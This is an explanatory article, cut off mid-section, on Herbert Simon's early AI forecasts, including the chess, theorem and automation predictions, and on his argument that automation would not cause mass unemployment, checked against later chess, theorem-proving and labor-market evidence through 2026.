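# Herbert Simon's early AI forecasts and his relaxed view of automation

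## What Simon and Newell predicted machines would do, 1957 to 1965

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Between 1957 and 1965 he published a series of forecasts about computers, the first jointly with his colleague Allen Newell. The technical forecasts, about what machines would be able to do by a given date, included a computer becoming world chess champion within ten years and machines being capable of any human work within about twenty years. The employment forecasts were about how automation (the replacement of human work, manual or mental, by machines) would affect jobs, wages and incomes. Simon was relaxed about these effects and expected no mass unemployment. The technical forecasts missed their dates, chess by three decades, and writers on AI still quote them as a warning against confident prediction.

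Simon came to computers from the study of organizations. According to the biographical entry *Herbert A. Simon*, he taught at the Graduate School of Industrial Administration of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon University, from 1949 to 1965, and then held a chair there in computer science and psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and by the end of it had begun to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978.

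As a physics freshman, Newell took every class that the mathematician George Pólya taught, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) write in *The Research of Allen Newell*. Pólya's book *How to Solve It* taught a method of solving problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search towards a solution without guaranteeing one. The forecasts rest on the idea that a computer could use such rules too.

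### The Logic Theorist

By 1957 Simon and Newell had a working program, the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. They had written it with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. John McCarthy, who later created the programming language Lisp, recalled in a letter held in the SAILDART archive (1987) that Simon and Newell were "the only people with actual results to report" at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the founding meeting of AI.

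The problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell built up logic from a handful of axioms. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) rated the problems about as difficult as high school geometry. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. One of the program's four rules, substitution, allowed it to replace p with "p or q" in "(p or p) implies p", provided it did so everywhere p appeared.

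Checking a finished proof is easy to mechanize, but finding one is harder because many moves are legal at each step and most lead nowhere useful. A program can in principle try everything, but Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive procedure would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. The Logic Theorist searched selectively, comparing the current state of the problem with the goal and choosing steps that reduced the difference. It could also reason backwards, a heuristic that This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* explains as imagining oneself already at the goal and asking what steps led there. An intermediate result that would yield the theorem then became a smaller problem to solve first. When one technique failed, the program tried another, and it gave up after working for some time without success.

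For the main experiment, Newell and colleagues used RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which performed about 15,000 operations a second. They stored the axioms in its memory and gave the program the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in their printed order. The program kept each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and most of the others took one to five minutes, though a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

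Two follow-up runs better show how far the method might extend. The researchers erased the proved theorems from memory and asked the program to prove only Theorem 2.12. It failed, although it had found a one-step proof in about ten seconds when the earlier theorems were in memory. The researchers then gave it one earlier result, Theorem 2.03, as a hint, and it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

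Newell and colleagues counted this sensitivity in the program's favor, since people also do better when the useful intermediate results come first. That is fair as psychology, but it makes extrapolation more worrying, because Whitehead and Russell had done part of the work by putting the theorems in order. Nobody arranges intermediate results in advance for a theorem that no one has thought of yet. The researchers also observed that the time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step of proof. If the growth is exponential, doubling a machine's speed adds only a fixed number of steps to the proofs it can find in the same time, and a deep theorem needs a great many.

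The comparison with brute force did not hold up well either. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) pointed out that a program by Hao Wang had since proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. So the exhaustive procedure that would have run for centuries was simply a bad one. People may well prove theorems by heuristics, as Simon and Newell believed, but a machine could prove these theorems without them.

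### The address of November 1957

Simon announced the predictions at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The text appeared in the society's journal early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In it, Simon and Newell explained that the content was joint although Simon alone had spoken, and quoted Genesis on the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau.

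Operations research is the use of mathematics to run organizations. According to Klahr and Leavitt, computers began to take over some of its problems, such as inventory control and production scheduling, in about 1955. Simon and Newell wanted to tell operations researchers what their field had not yet addressed. The printed text begins with a short history of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines. Judging by the page references in the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, this history fills most of the first three of the text's ten pages. The text then draws the distinction on which the rest depends.

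The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints passages that define a well-structured problem as one that people can formulate explicitly and in numbers, then solve by known and feasible computation. Any other problem is ill-structured. Its variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague. Simon asked, for example, how anyone would measure the quality of an educational system. Or the problem may be clear but have no practical step-by-step method of solution, which Simon thought true of most practical problems. Chess is one such problem, since its rules and goal are exact but no computer can work through all the possible games.

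Simon argued that most of the decisions an executive faces, including most of the very important ones, are closer to ill-structured than to well-structured. Operations research had so far helped the production-scheduling clerk more than the vice-president. But people do somehow solve ill-structured problems, and Simon reasoned that if they do it by heuristics, and a programmer can write those heuristics down, then a computer can do it too. He concluded, "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans".

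Simon warned the audience that examples of successful programs were "still very few". Researchers had described the Logic Theorist most fully. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications for a manufacturer, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music using, Simon believed, the counterpoint of Palestrina, and "a competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting.

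From these developments, and from the speed of research, Simon drew four predictions, each to come true within ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
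4. Most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs" or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Retellings often cut the fourth prediction short. Conversable Economist, for instance, ends it at "qualitative statements", while Dreyfus includes the last clause, as do Gigerenzer and Goldstein. Without that clause, the prediction would come true by default, because psychologists had always made qualitative statements. In the full version, those statements have to be about programs, so most of the profession would have had to adopt Simon and Newell's view of the mind within a decade.

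Newell and colleagues held that explaining a piece of behavior meant supplying a program that would produce it. This is why the list of predictions about machines includes one about psychology. They insisted that they were not comparing brains with electrical hardware. A program, they wrote, was no more an analogy to a person's behavior than a differential equation is to the behavior of the circuit it describes. Simon held this view for life, and decades later told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he did not consider the idea that the mind is a computer to be a metaphor. If a program that proves theorems is already a psychological theory, then progress in programming is progress in psychology, and the fourth prediction follows from the same work as the other three. However, it depends on what psychologists choose to believe rather than on what computers can do.

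Some of the predictions are also harder to test than others. Anyone can see who holds the chess title, but people can disagree about whether a theorem is "important" or music has "considerable" aesthetic value, and somebody has to pick the critics who judge the music.

Simon and Newell knew the difficulties of chess better than those of their other three predictions. In 1955 Newell surveyed the problems of programming the game and judged the mechanisms he suggested so complicated that it was "impossible to predict whether they will work", as Dreyfus reports. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos produced a program that played legal but weak chess on a reduced board and could beat a beginner. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on the full board. Both programs were near the bottom of the range of human skill, far below a world champion.

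Simon and Newell nevertheless grew more confident. In 1958, with Shaw, they described their chess program, which was not yet fully debugged. That year they added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the problem-solving power needed for the theorem and the music. Dreyfus thought this reckless, and the record at the time supports him on chess and theorem-proving. Two years of steady results can justify expecting more results, but they are little evidence of how far away the goal is. Simon gave his Pittsburgh audience no estimate of that distance, such as how much deeper a program would have to search to find an important theorem than a textbook one.

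Besides the four dated predictions, Simon made a broader, undated claim. He said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that their powers would grow until "in a visible future" they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. At the close, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* reproduces, he again told the operations researchers that it was now possible to deal scientifically with ill-structured problems and so "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind".

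### Bellman's objection

The first published attack came from inside operations research. The journal received a letter in March 1958 from Richard Bellman, a RAND mathematician who had invented dynamic programming, a method for solving problems in stages. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* sardonically advises anyone who hopes to be honored as a prophet in his own time to follow what Bellman called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions."

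Bellman's more serious complaint was that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those terms mean for a machine. Gigerenzer and Goldstein add that he saw mysticism in such talk. The complaint has some force even for a reader who expects machines to do everything Simon promised. A program that adjusts its stored results after each success learns in one sense, but someone who hears that machines now learn may also credit them with the other ways a child learns.

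Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, addressed in turn Bellman's three charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They also defended their vocabulary, writing that they had not explained the terms because they used them to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

This answer was at least clear. Simon and Newell used "thinking" in its ordinary sense, tied to behavior, so anyone could hold a machine to the standard that people apply to one another. Later failures could therefore embarrass them, which a technical sense that applied only to computers would have prevented. But they left the other half of Bellman's point unanswered. Even if thinking is defined by behavior, one can still ask whether a few dozen proofs in elementary logic and some weak chess were enough in 1957 to announce that thinking machines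 had arrived.

### The forecasts of 1960

Three years after the banquet, Simon returned to the subject before an audience of managers. The Carnegie business school was marking its tenth anniversary with a volume of essays, and the editors asked him to answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Langlois (2002) quotes the essay at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

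The central forecast was wider than anything in the 1957 list. Simon wrote that within "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible for machines to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". He reasoned that programs were taking over a growing range of thinking and deciding, while engineers were rapidly automating production and clerical work. On the same schedule, he expected a theory of the mind that had been extensively tested by experiment and covered emotions, attitudes and values as well as reasoning. This broadened the fourth prediction of 1957 and gave it a later date.

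Simon expected machines to match the human brain before the human body. He said that duplicating the brain's power to solve problems and handle information was "not far off", and that he would be surprised if it took more than a decade, which put the date at about 1970. But "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Many people would have guessed the reverse, since walking across a field seems to take less intelligence than running a company. Simon's list of what humans still did best included the flexible use of the senses and hands, and the use of legs "on rough terrain as well as smooth".

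The two forecasts are consistent if "much further" means more than ten years but well short of twenty-five, though they can look inconsistent because organizations employ many people for their eyes and hands. They are easier to reconcile given Simon's observation that designers can make a mechanism work in a complicated world either by giving it the flexibility to cope or by simplifying the world around it. Langlois illustrates the second approach with the railroad, which crosses rough country only because somebody has first laid a level track. Similarly, a factory doesn't need a robot that handles any object in any position if its engineers make sure every part arrives in the same place, facing the same way.

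Simon continued these forecasts in his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*. In a hostile review for *The Michigan Daily*, Gray (1970), a graduate student, lists its predictions for less than twenty-five years ahead: a nearly automatic factory that could, within limits, repair itself, similarly automated offices, and machines that could handle even decisions that follow no set procedure. By 1985 there would also be "a pretty good understanding of how the human mind works". According to Gray, Simon expected automation to affect teaching and psychiatry deeply and to extend to the work of physicians and corporate vice-presidents.

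### The twenty-year sentence

In his best-known sentence from these years, Simon wrote that "within twenty years" machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". This forecast was broader than the one in the 1960 essay, which covered only functions in organizations and gave the time as "much less than twenty-five years".

Writers disagree about the source of the forecast. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the website AIWS attribute it to Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online collection of AI forecasts, attributes it to his *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) and gives the deadline as 1985. The two books are easy to confuse. The page *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* lists them as one work with two titles, although Harper & Row published the first at 50 pages and the second at 111.

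Simon's twenty-year deadline fell in 1980 if he published the disputed sentence in 1960, or in 1985 if he first wrote it for the later book. The earlier date is somewhat more likely. The 1965 book reprints earlier essays, so a later reader could find a sentence from 1960 there and misdate it, but nobody could have found a sentence from 1965 in a book published in 1960. An attribution can also simply be wrong, however, and the date remains uncertain without a page number from the 1960 edition. It is safest to give the deadline as 1980 or 1985.

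AGIRecord and AIWS quote the sentence by itself, so their quotations don't show whether Simon immediately qualified it. He did qualify a similar prediction in the 1960 essay, within a few pages. He wrote that predicting people would be able to build thinking and deciding machines "says nothing of how we shall use them". Their use would depend on comparative advantage, meaning which tasks machines did relatively better than people, even if they did every task better. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND paper, makes a similar point that as the technical problems of programming are solved, the choice between a person and a computer depends less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences. On this reasoning, a company could still have good reason to hire people even if a machine could do any job there.

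## Why Simon expected automation without mass unemployment

When Simon argued that companies would still hire people, many Americans expected automation to leave millions without work. In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. The committee (1964) argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labor. Most people can buy things only because they have jobs, so a worker who loses a job to a machine also stops being a customer, and other workers lose their jobs as a result. The committee asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

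The committee had some evidence for its alarm. Official unemployment had been at or above 5.5% since the start of the decade, and was about 30% among Black teenagers. It also thought that the official count of 4 million unemployed left out people who had given up looking, and that over 8 million people who wanted jobs had none.

In August 1964 Congress set up a fourteen-member commission on automation that included the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. According to Akst's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), the commission said in its 1966 report that technology caused little of the country's unemployment, but acknowledged that it displaced particular workers, at least for a time.

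Simon's *The Shape of Automation* came out between the memorandum and the report. He called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. Bell explained in The New York Review of Books in November 1965 that Simon expected computers to do revolutionary things in decision-making and problem-solving, but did not expect them to disrupt the economy.

### Bookkeepers and stenographers

Simon first argued from comparative advantage, using an example that Bell quotes. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of stenography. As long as computer time is scarce, an employer does best to use computers for bookkeeping and people for dictation. Simon therefore expected bookkeepers to become a smaller share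 of employees and stenographers a larger one, even though computers were faster at both jobs.

The example has no prices, so the ones used here are hypothetical and not Simon's. If an hour of computer time costs $300, the computer does an hour of a stenographer's work for $3, so no employer will pay a stenographer more than $3 an hour. The same reasoning limits a bookkeeper to 30 cents. If the price of computer time then falls to $30 an hour, the stenographer can earn at most 30 cents and the bookkeeper 3 cents. Dictation still pays ten times as much as bookkeeping, but less than a quarter of the 1965 federal minimum wage of $1.25. Comparative advantage ensures that a person is relatively best at some task, but not that the task pays a living wage.

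If computer time falls from $300 to $30 an hour, and an hour of dictation is still worth a hundredth of an hour of computer time, a stenographer's hourly pay falls from $3 to 30 cents. How much this hurts the stenographer depends on other prices. If computers made everything stenographers buy, and all those prices also fell tenfold, 30 cents would buy what $3 used to. But rent might not fall, because cheaper computing does not create more land.

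### The wage argument

Simon did have an argument about wages, in the first chapter of the book. The economist Joshua Gans sets it out in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). Simon imagined an economy that makes a single good, which people either consume or save and use as capital. Making one unit of the good takes *a* hours of labor and *b* units of capital. If the wage is *w*, the interest rate is *r* and the good sells for 1, competition makes the cost of a unit equal to its price:

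*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

An invention reduces *a* or *b*. At the old wage, a unit now costs less than 1 to make, so producers earn a profit and try to expand. The number of workers is fixed, so producers bid up the wage until the profit is gone. Savers don't share in the gain, because Simon assumed they would supply as much capital as producers wanted at the same interest rate. The wage therefore rises whether the invention saves labor or capital.

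Simon noted one exception. An invention might save labor but need so much more capital that it pushed interest rates "sharply upward". Some hypothetical numbers show both the rule and the exception:

| Case | Labor (*a*) | Capital (*b*) | Interest (*r*) | Wage (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Invention saves labor | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.13 |
| Invention saves capital | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
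| Saves labor, needs more capital | 0.4 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.99 |
| The same, but interest rises | 0.4 | 0.55 | 20% | 0.85 |

Gans points out that the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning rediscovered Simon's result in 2019, in a more general form with many goods and several types of worker. Simon's version has only one type of worker, so it cannot show whether some workers lose while others gain. Caselli and Manning concluded that new technology is unlikely to reduce every worker's wage, and that it raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. In a comment below Gans's post, the economist Ben Moll mentions a project in which Simon's result no longer holds because capital is harder to supply.

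The argument also assumes that every method of production needs some labor. If a machine could make a unit of the good from 0.8 units of capital and no labor, a case beyond Simon's own treatment, capital would earn 25%. More saving would never lower that return, because the machines could not run short of workers. Simon's argument requires interest to stay at 10%, but it would rise to 25%, and the original method could then pay workers only 0.75, down from 0.90. If the machine needed only 0.5 units of capital, the wage would fall to zero.

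This case is awkward for Simon because he also predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But a capable machine won't be used if it is unprofitable. A machine that needed 0.95 units of capital could also replace every worker, but at 10% interest its output would cost 1.045 to make and sell for 1, so nobody would use it. Simon's forecasts of fully capable machines and continued employment are compatible as long as those machines remain too expensive to use for every job.

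### Horses and compensation

Gray reports that Simon's book discussed a comparison between people and horses, a kind of worker that machines had already replaced for good. A horse "could no longer produce enough to pay its keep", and the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1915 to 2 million in 1960.

According to Gans, Simon answered that the existence of horses depended on the market. When demand for horses fell, their number soon fell too, which does not necessarily happen with people. This difference matters to the wage argument because the gains from an invention go to whatever is in fixed supply, which for Simon was labor. Horses are more like capital, since owners breed them only while they are profitable. But a fixed supply helps workers only while production needs them. If it doesn't, their number cannot fall to match demand, so they have to accept lower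 pay.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the comparison with horses further in December 1966, when he reviewed the automation commission's report for The New York Review of Books. He imagined a commission of horses meeting in 1907. Horse employment had grown for as long as anyone could remember, hours were getting shorter and each horse was eating more oats. The commission would have projected that these trends would continue. If jobs became scarce, horses that could vote would probably have obtained tax cuts and more public spending, but these measures would not have stopped tractors from replacing them.

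Leontief did not think a democracy would let this happen to people. He added that horses who owned stocks and bonds would have prospered long after the last draft animal lost its job. He saw the problem as how to divide income between workers and the owners of capital, and he singled out the commission's suggestion that Congress study a negative income tax, which would pay families whose income fell below a minimum.

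Simon also wrote that the society that benefits from a change "should compensate generously those who would otherwise be harmed by it". Gray, who quotes this rule, thought it a show of virtue and remarked that Simon had evidently not talked to the coal miners left behind in Appalachia. The rule is sensible, but it is a moral claim, and the wage argument does not show that those who gain from automation would compensate those who lose.

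### Heilbroner, Bell and Nilsson

Heilbroner attacked Simon's book in a March 1966 review. In the passages that Akst quotes, he granted that the economy might employ most people "as psychiatrists, artists, or whatever", but thought there was a limit to what they would buy from one another. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000 by 2006, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner projected the same growth to $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 after a century, and wrote that he could hardly imagine demand without a ceiling "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium".

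In his reply, published in The New York Review of Books that May, Simon asked whether Heilbroner thought the two of them would have trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average he projected for 1986, or even $28,000. He had "great respect" for people's ability to find ways to spend far more than that, given a little warning. After half a century of rapid technological change, US unemployment was below 4% and falling, which he took as proof that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have work. The world's economic problems, he wrote, were still "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". Answering another critic in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, he mocked a future in which people would eat until they vomited, yet be unable to buy food because they had no jobs.

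Simon made the stronger case in this exchange. Heilbroner's argument depended on people's wants running out, and there was little sign of that in 1966. But Simon's figures came from a period when machines still required many people to work with them, so the figures could not show what would happen if that changed.

Bell had reached similar conclusions about jobs before reading Simon. Writing in The New York Review of Books in August 1965, he blamed unemployment on slow growth. If 70 million workers each produce 3% more every year, the economy has to add about two million jobs a year just to keep up, and more as the labor force grows. Where demand was growing, automation did little harm. A survey of 1,325,000 federal employees found that computers had displaced only 1,628 of them in three years, and no more than 2% of those, about 33 people, had lost their jobs. After reading *The Shape of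 Automation*, Bell recommended it as "the best short study on the subject".

But part of Bell's evidence was that computers were not doing much. He cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which found that only 14 could use computers to control production in the coming decade. In November he added that, according to evidence gathered for the commission, any technology likely to have a substantial effect on the economy before 1975 was already in use. These are good reasons to expect few job losses soon, but they are also reasons to doubt Simon's technical forecasts, and they are little help in predicting employment if those forecasts came true.

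The AI researcher Nils Nilsson gave more weight than Simon to the possibility that machines would no longer need workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and that people should welcome this because most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He traced the fear of automation to one economic and one psychological cause, and discussed how to move to the economy that AI would make possible. Nilsson was as radical as Simon about the technology, but his view of work was closer to that of the Triple Revolution committee. If Simon's wage argument held, workers would grow richer and could choose to work less. They would first need another source of income to have that choice if machines no longer needed them.

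### Incomes and jobs since 1966

Simon's income projections were much too high. The US consumer price index rose about 3.4-fold from 1966 to 1986 and 6.2-fold from 1966 to 2006. The table compares his projections, adjusted for inflation with this index, with rounded Census figures for family income.

| Year | Simon's average, 1966 dollars | In that year's dollars | Actual mean | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
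| 1986 | $14,000 | $47,000 | $35,000 | $29,000 |
| 2006 | $28,000 | $174,000 | $77,000 | $58,000 |

Mean income was about three quarters of Simon's projection for 1986 and less than half of his projection for 2006. Median family income was only a third of the 2006 projection. Part of the error was in the growth rate. Heilbroner described it as 3% a year, but doubling every twenty years requires about 3.5%, and real family incomes grew far more slowly. The mean also grew faster than the median, as more of the growth went to families near the top.

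Some workers did worse. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for men without a high school diploma. The share of men outside the formal labor force tripled to 18% between 1960 and 2009. Automation accounts for only part of this, since Akst blames both trade and technology for the lost jobs, and 2009 was a recession year. Even so, the unemployment rate leaves out men who have stopped looking for work, as the Triple Revolution committee had complained in 1964.

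Simon's prediction about unemployment has held up well. The rate rose above 10% in 1982, and *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts that unemployment seemed at the time to be rising from one business cycle to the next, but it came down again. In November 2026 the rate was 4.0%, about the same as when Simon answered Heilbroner, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026).

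*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend. The two numbers measure different things, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but they fit Simon's expectation that work would move rather than disappear.

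The evidence on young workers is more mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

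### If machines could do nearly all work

Unemployment is low in 2026, as both Simon and his critics should expect while production still needs people. Machines can now do a good deal of skilled mental work, but they are a long way from doing nearly all human work cheaply. Until they can, displaced workers have other jobs to move to, and employers compete for a limited number of workers. Simon and his critics disagree about what happens when those conditions no longer hold, which economists can for now study only with models.

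In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, where computing power, or compute, can do all economically valuable work. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, he writes that much of today's work "may never be automated", because compute has more important uses.

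People may still have jobs, for much the same reason as Simon's stenographers. As in that example, wages depend on opportunity cost. They converge to what the compute that could do the same work would be worth in its best other use. In the long run, output in the model is linear in compute and labor, so an extra hour of work adds the same amount however much compute there is. Growth then comes from compute while wages level off, and labor's share of national income falls towards zero. In Simon's result, by contrast, every invention raised wages as long as interest rates stayed the same. Labor's falling share doesn't by itself make workers poorer, since wages can stay constant while the economy grows, but nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

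Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call these predictions striking, and note that they assume a world with "abundant computing resources". Others doubt that machines will do all of the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds separate costs for automating mental and physical tasks, and finds that labor can keep a positive share of income if people still do some of the physical tasks. Simon might have recognized this economy, since he thought in 1960 that engineers were further from replacing hands and legs than from replacing the brain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is human verification, which includes checking machines' work, and concludes that "humans will indeed be missed". If either paper is right, production will still need people, as Simon's wage argument assumed.

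## How the technical forecasts turned out

Whether production still needs people depends on what machines can do, and Simon expected them to be capable of all human work by 1980 or 1985. His four predictions of 1957 were due earlier, in November 1967. In *OMNI Interview*, Stewart (1994) asked him about the rosy predictions of AI researchers. Simon replied that all except chess "actually took place in the following ten years" and conceded that chess would take forty years.

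### Chess

The strongest program at the deadline was probably Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. Greenblatt was a good player, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he built fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge into the program. In January 1967 it entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, where it drew one game and lost four. A report of the event, reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017), gave it a provisional rating of 1239 and described it as a beginner with "a couple of pretty combinations" and a very weak endgame. Later that year its rating reached 1400, the level of a good high-school player and, according to *Computer Chess and Search*, better than most casual players.

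World champions of the period were rated around 2650. By the standard rating formula, a player 1,250 points weaker should score less than one point in a thousand games. The formula is unreliable for gaps that large, but the forecast clearly missed by a wide margin.

Thirty years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) give the speeds and results of their machines in *Deep Blue*, and the table compares these with Mac Hack's.

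| Year | Machine | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | about 10 | Rated 1400 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | about 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, first version | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 2–4 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, second version | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

Deep Blue never held the world chess title, since only people can compete for it. Simon's forecast made an exception for rules that bar a computer. Read literally, that exception could have excused him forever, but to his credit he never used it.

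Simon had expected a different kind of machine to win. The chess program that he, Newell and Shaw described in 1958 was, according to Dr. Dobb's, the first that aimed to imitate the way grandmasters play. For each of a few goals, such as keeping material even, controlling the center and developing the pieces, a routine generated only the moves that served that goal. The program then looked ahead from those moves until it reached stable positions, and it could accept the first move that was good enough instead of comparing them all. It played badly, and Simon admitted to Stewart that a "pretty bright" ten-year-old had beaten it.

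Simon thought the approach was right because people search so little. *Computer intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports a talk in which he said that a person facing a difficult position probably examines no more than 100 branches of the game tree, and that a grandmaster differs from an amateur by examining the right ones. Deep Blue examined roughly 20 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move. Its 480 specially designed chips together searched every line of play to an average depth of about six moves by each side, and followed forcing lines much further. It scored the resulting positions on more than 8,000 features.

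Both programs used alpha-beta pruning, which the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* counts among the fundamental ideas of computer chess. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. This saves a great deal of computation without changing the move the program chooses. The 1958 program's goals were riskier, because the program would never consider a good move that served none of them.

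In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), a pair of articles published after the match, grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited Deep Blue's "brute calculating ability". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed. They estimated that each extra half-move of search depth multiplied Deep Blue's work by four or five, so doubling its speed since 1996 had added only a fraction of a half-move. Yet every grandmaster watching saw a qualitative change in its play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge.

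The machine's builders support them on this. Campbell and colleagues write that they considered the search good enough after the 1996 match, and spent most of the following year on the function that evaluates positions. That work explains why the 1997 machine was better than its predecessor, but both machines needed a large search to compete with Kasparov at all. A program with the same knowledge that searched only 100 positions would have lost badly. Even Simon and Munakata described Deep Blue's basic strategy as "not meant to imitate a human".

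The forecast named no method, so the win counts as fulfilling it, though thirty years late. The win gives much weaker support to the reasoning behind the forecast. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein observe, Simon wanted to extract experts' strategies and teach them to the computer, but computers came to win at chess by a different method. Google's AlphaZero departed even further from his plan in 2017. It started with only the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself.

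### An important new theorem

Simon did not tell Stewart which theorem a computer had proved by 1967. The best candidate is a lemma about lattices, a type of ordered structure. A program called SAM V produced it in 1966 while working interactively with mathematicians. The lemma was new and settled a small open question, but few mathematicians would call it important.

Three later results are better known. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. The theorem was certainly important, but Appel and Haken devised the proof themselves and used the computer for the casework.

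The Robbins conjecture is closer to what Simon described. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Alfred Tarski and other logicians failed to settle the question, though people later showed that proving a simpler condition would be enough. In October 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found the proof after searching for about eight days.

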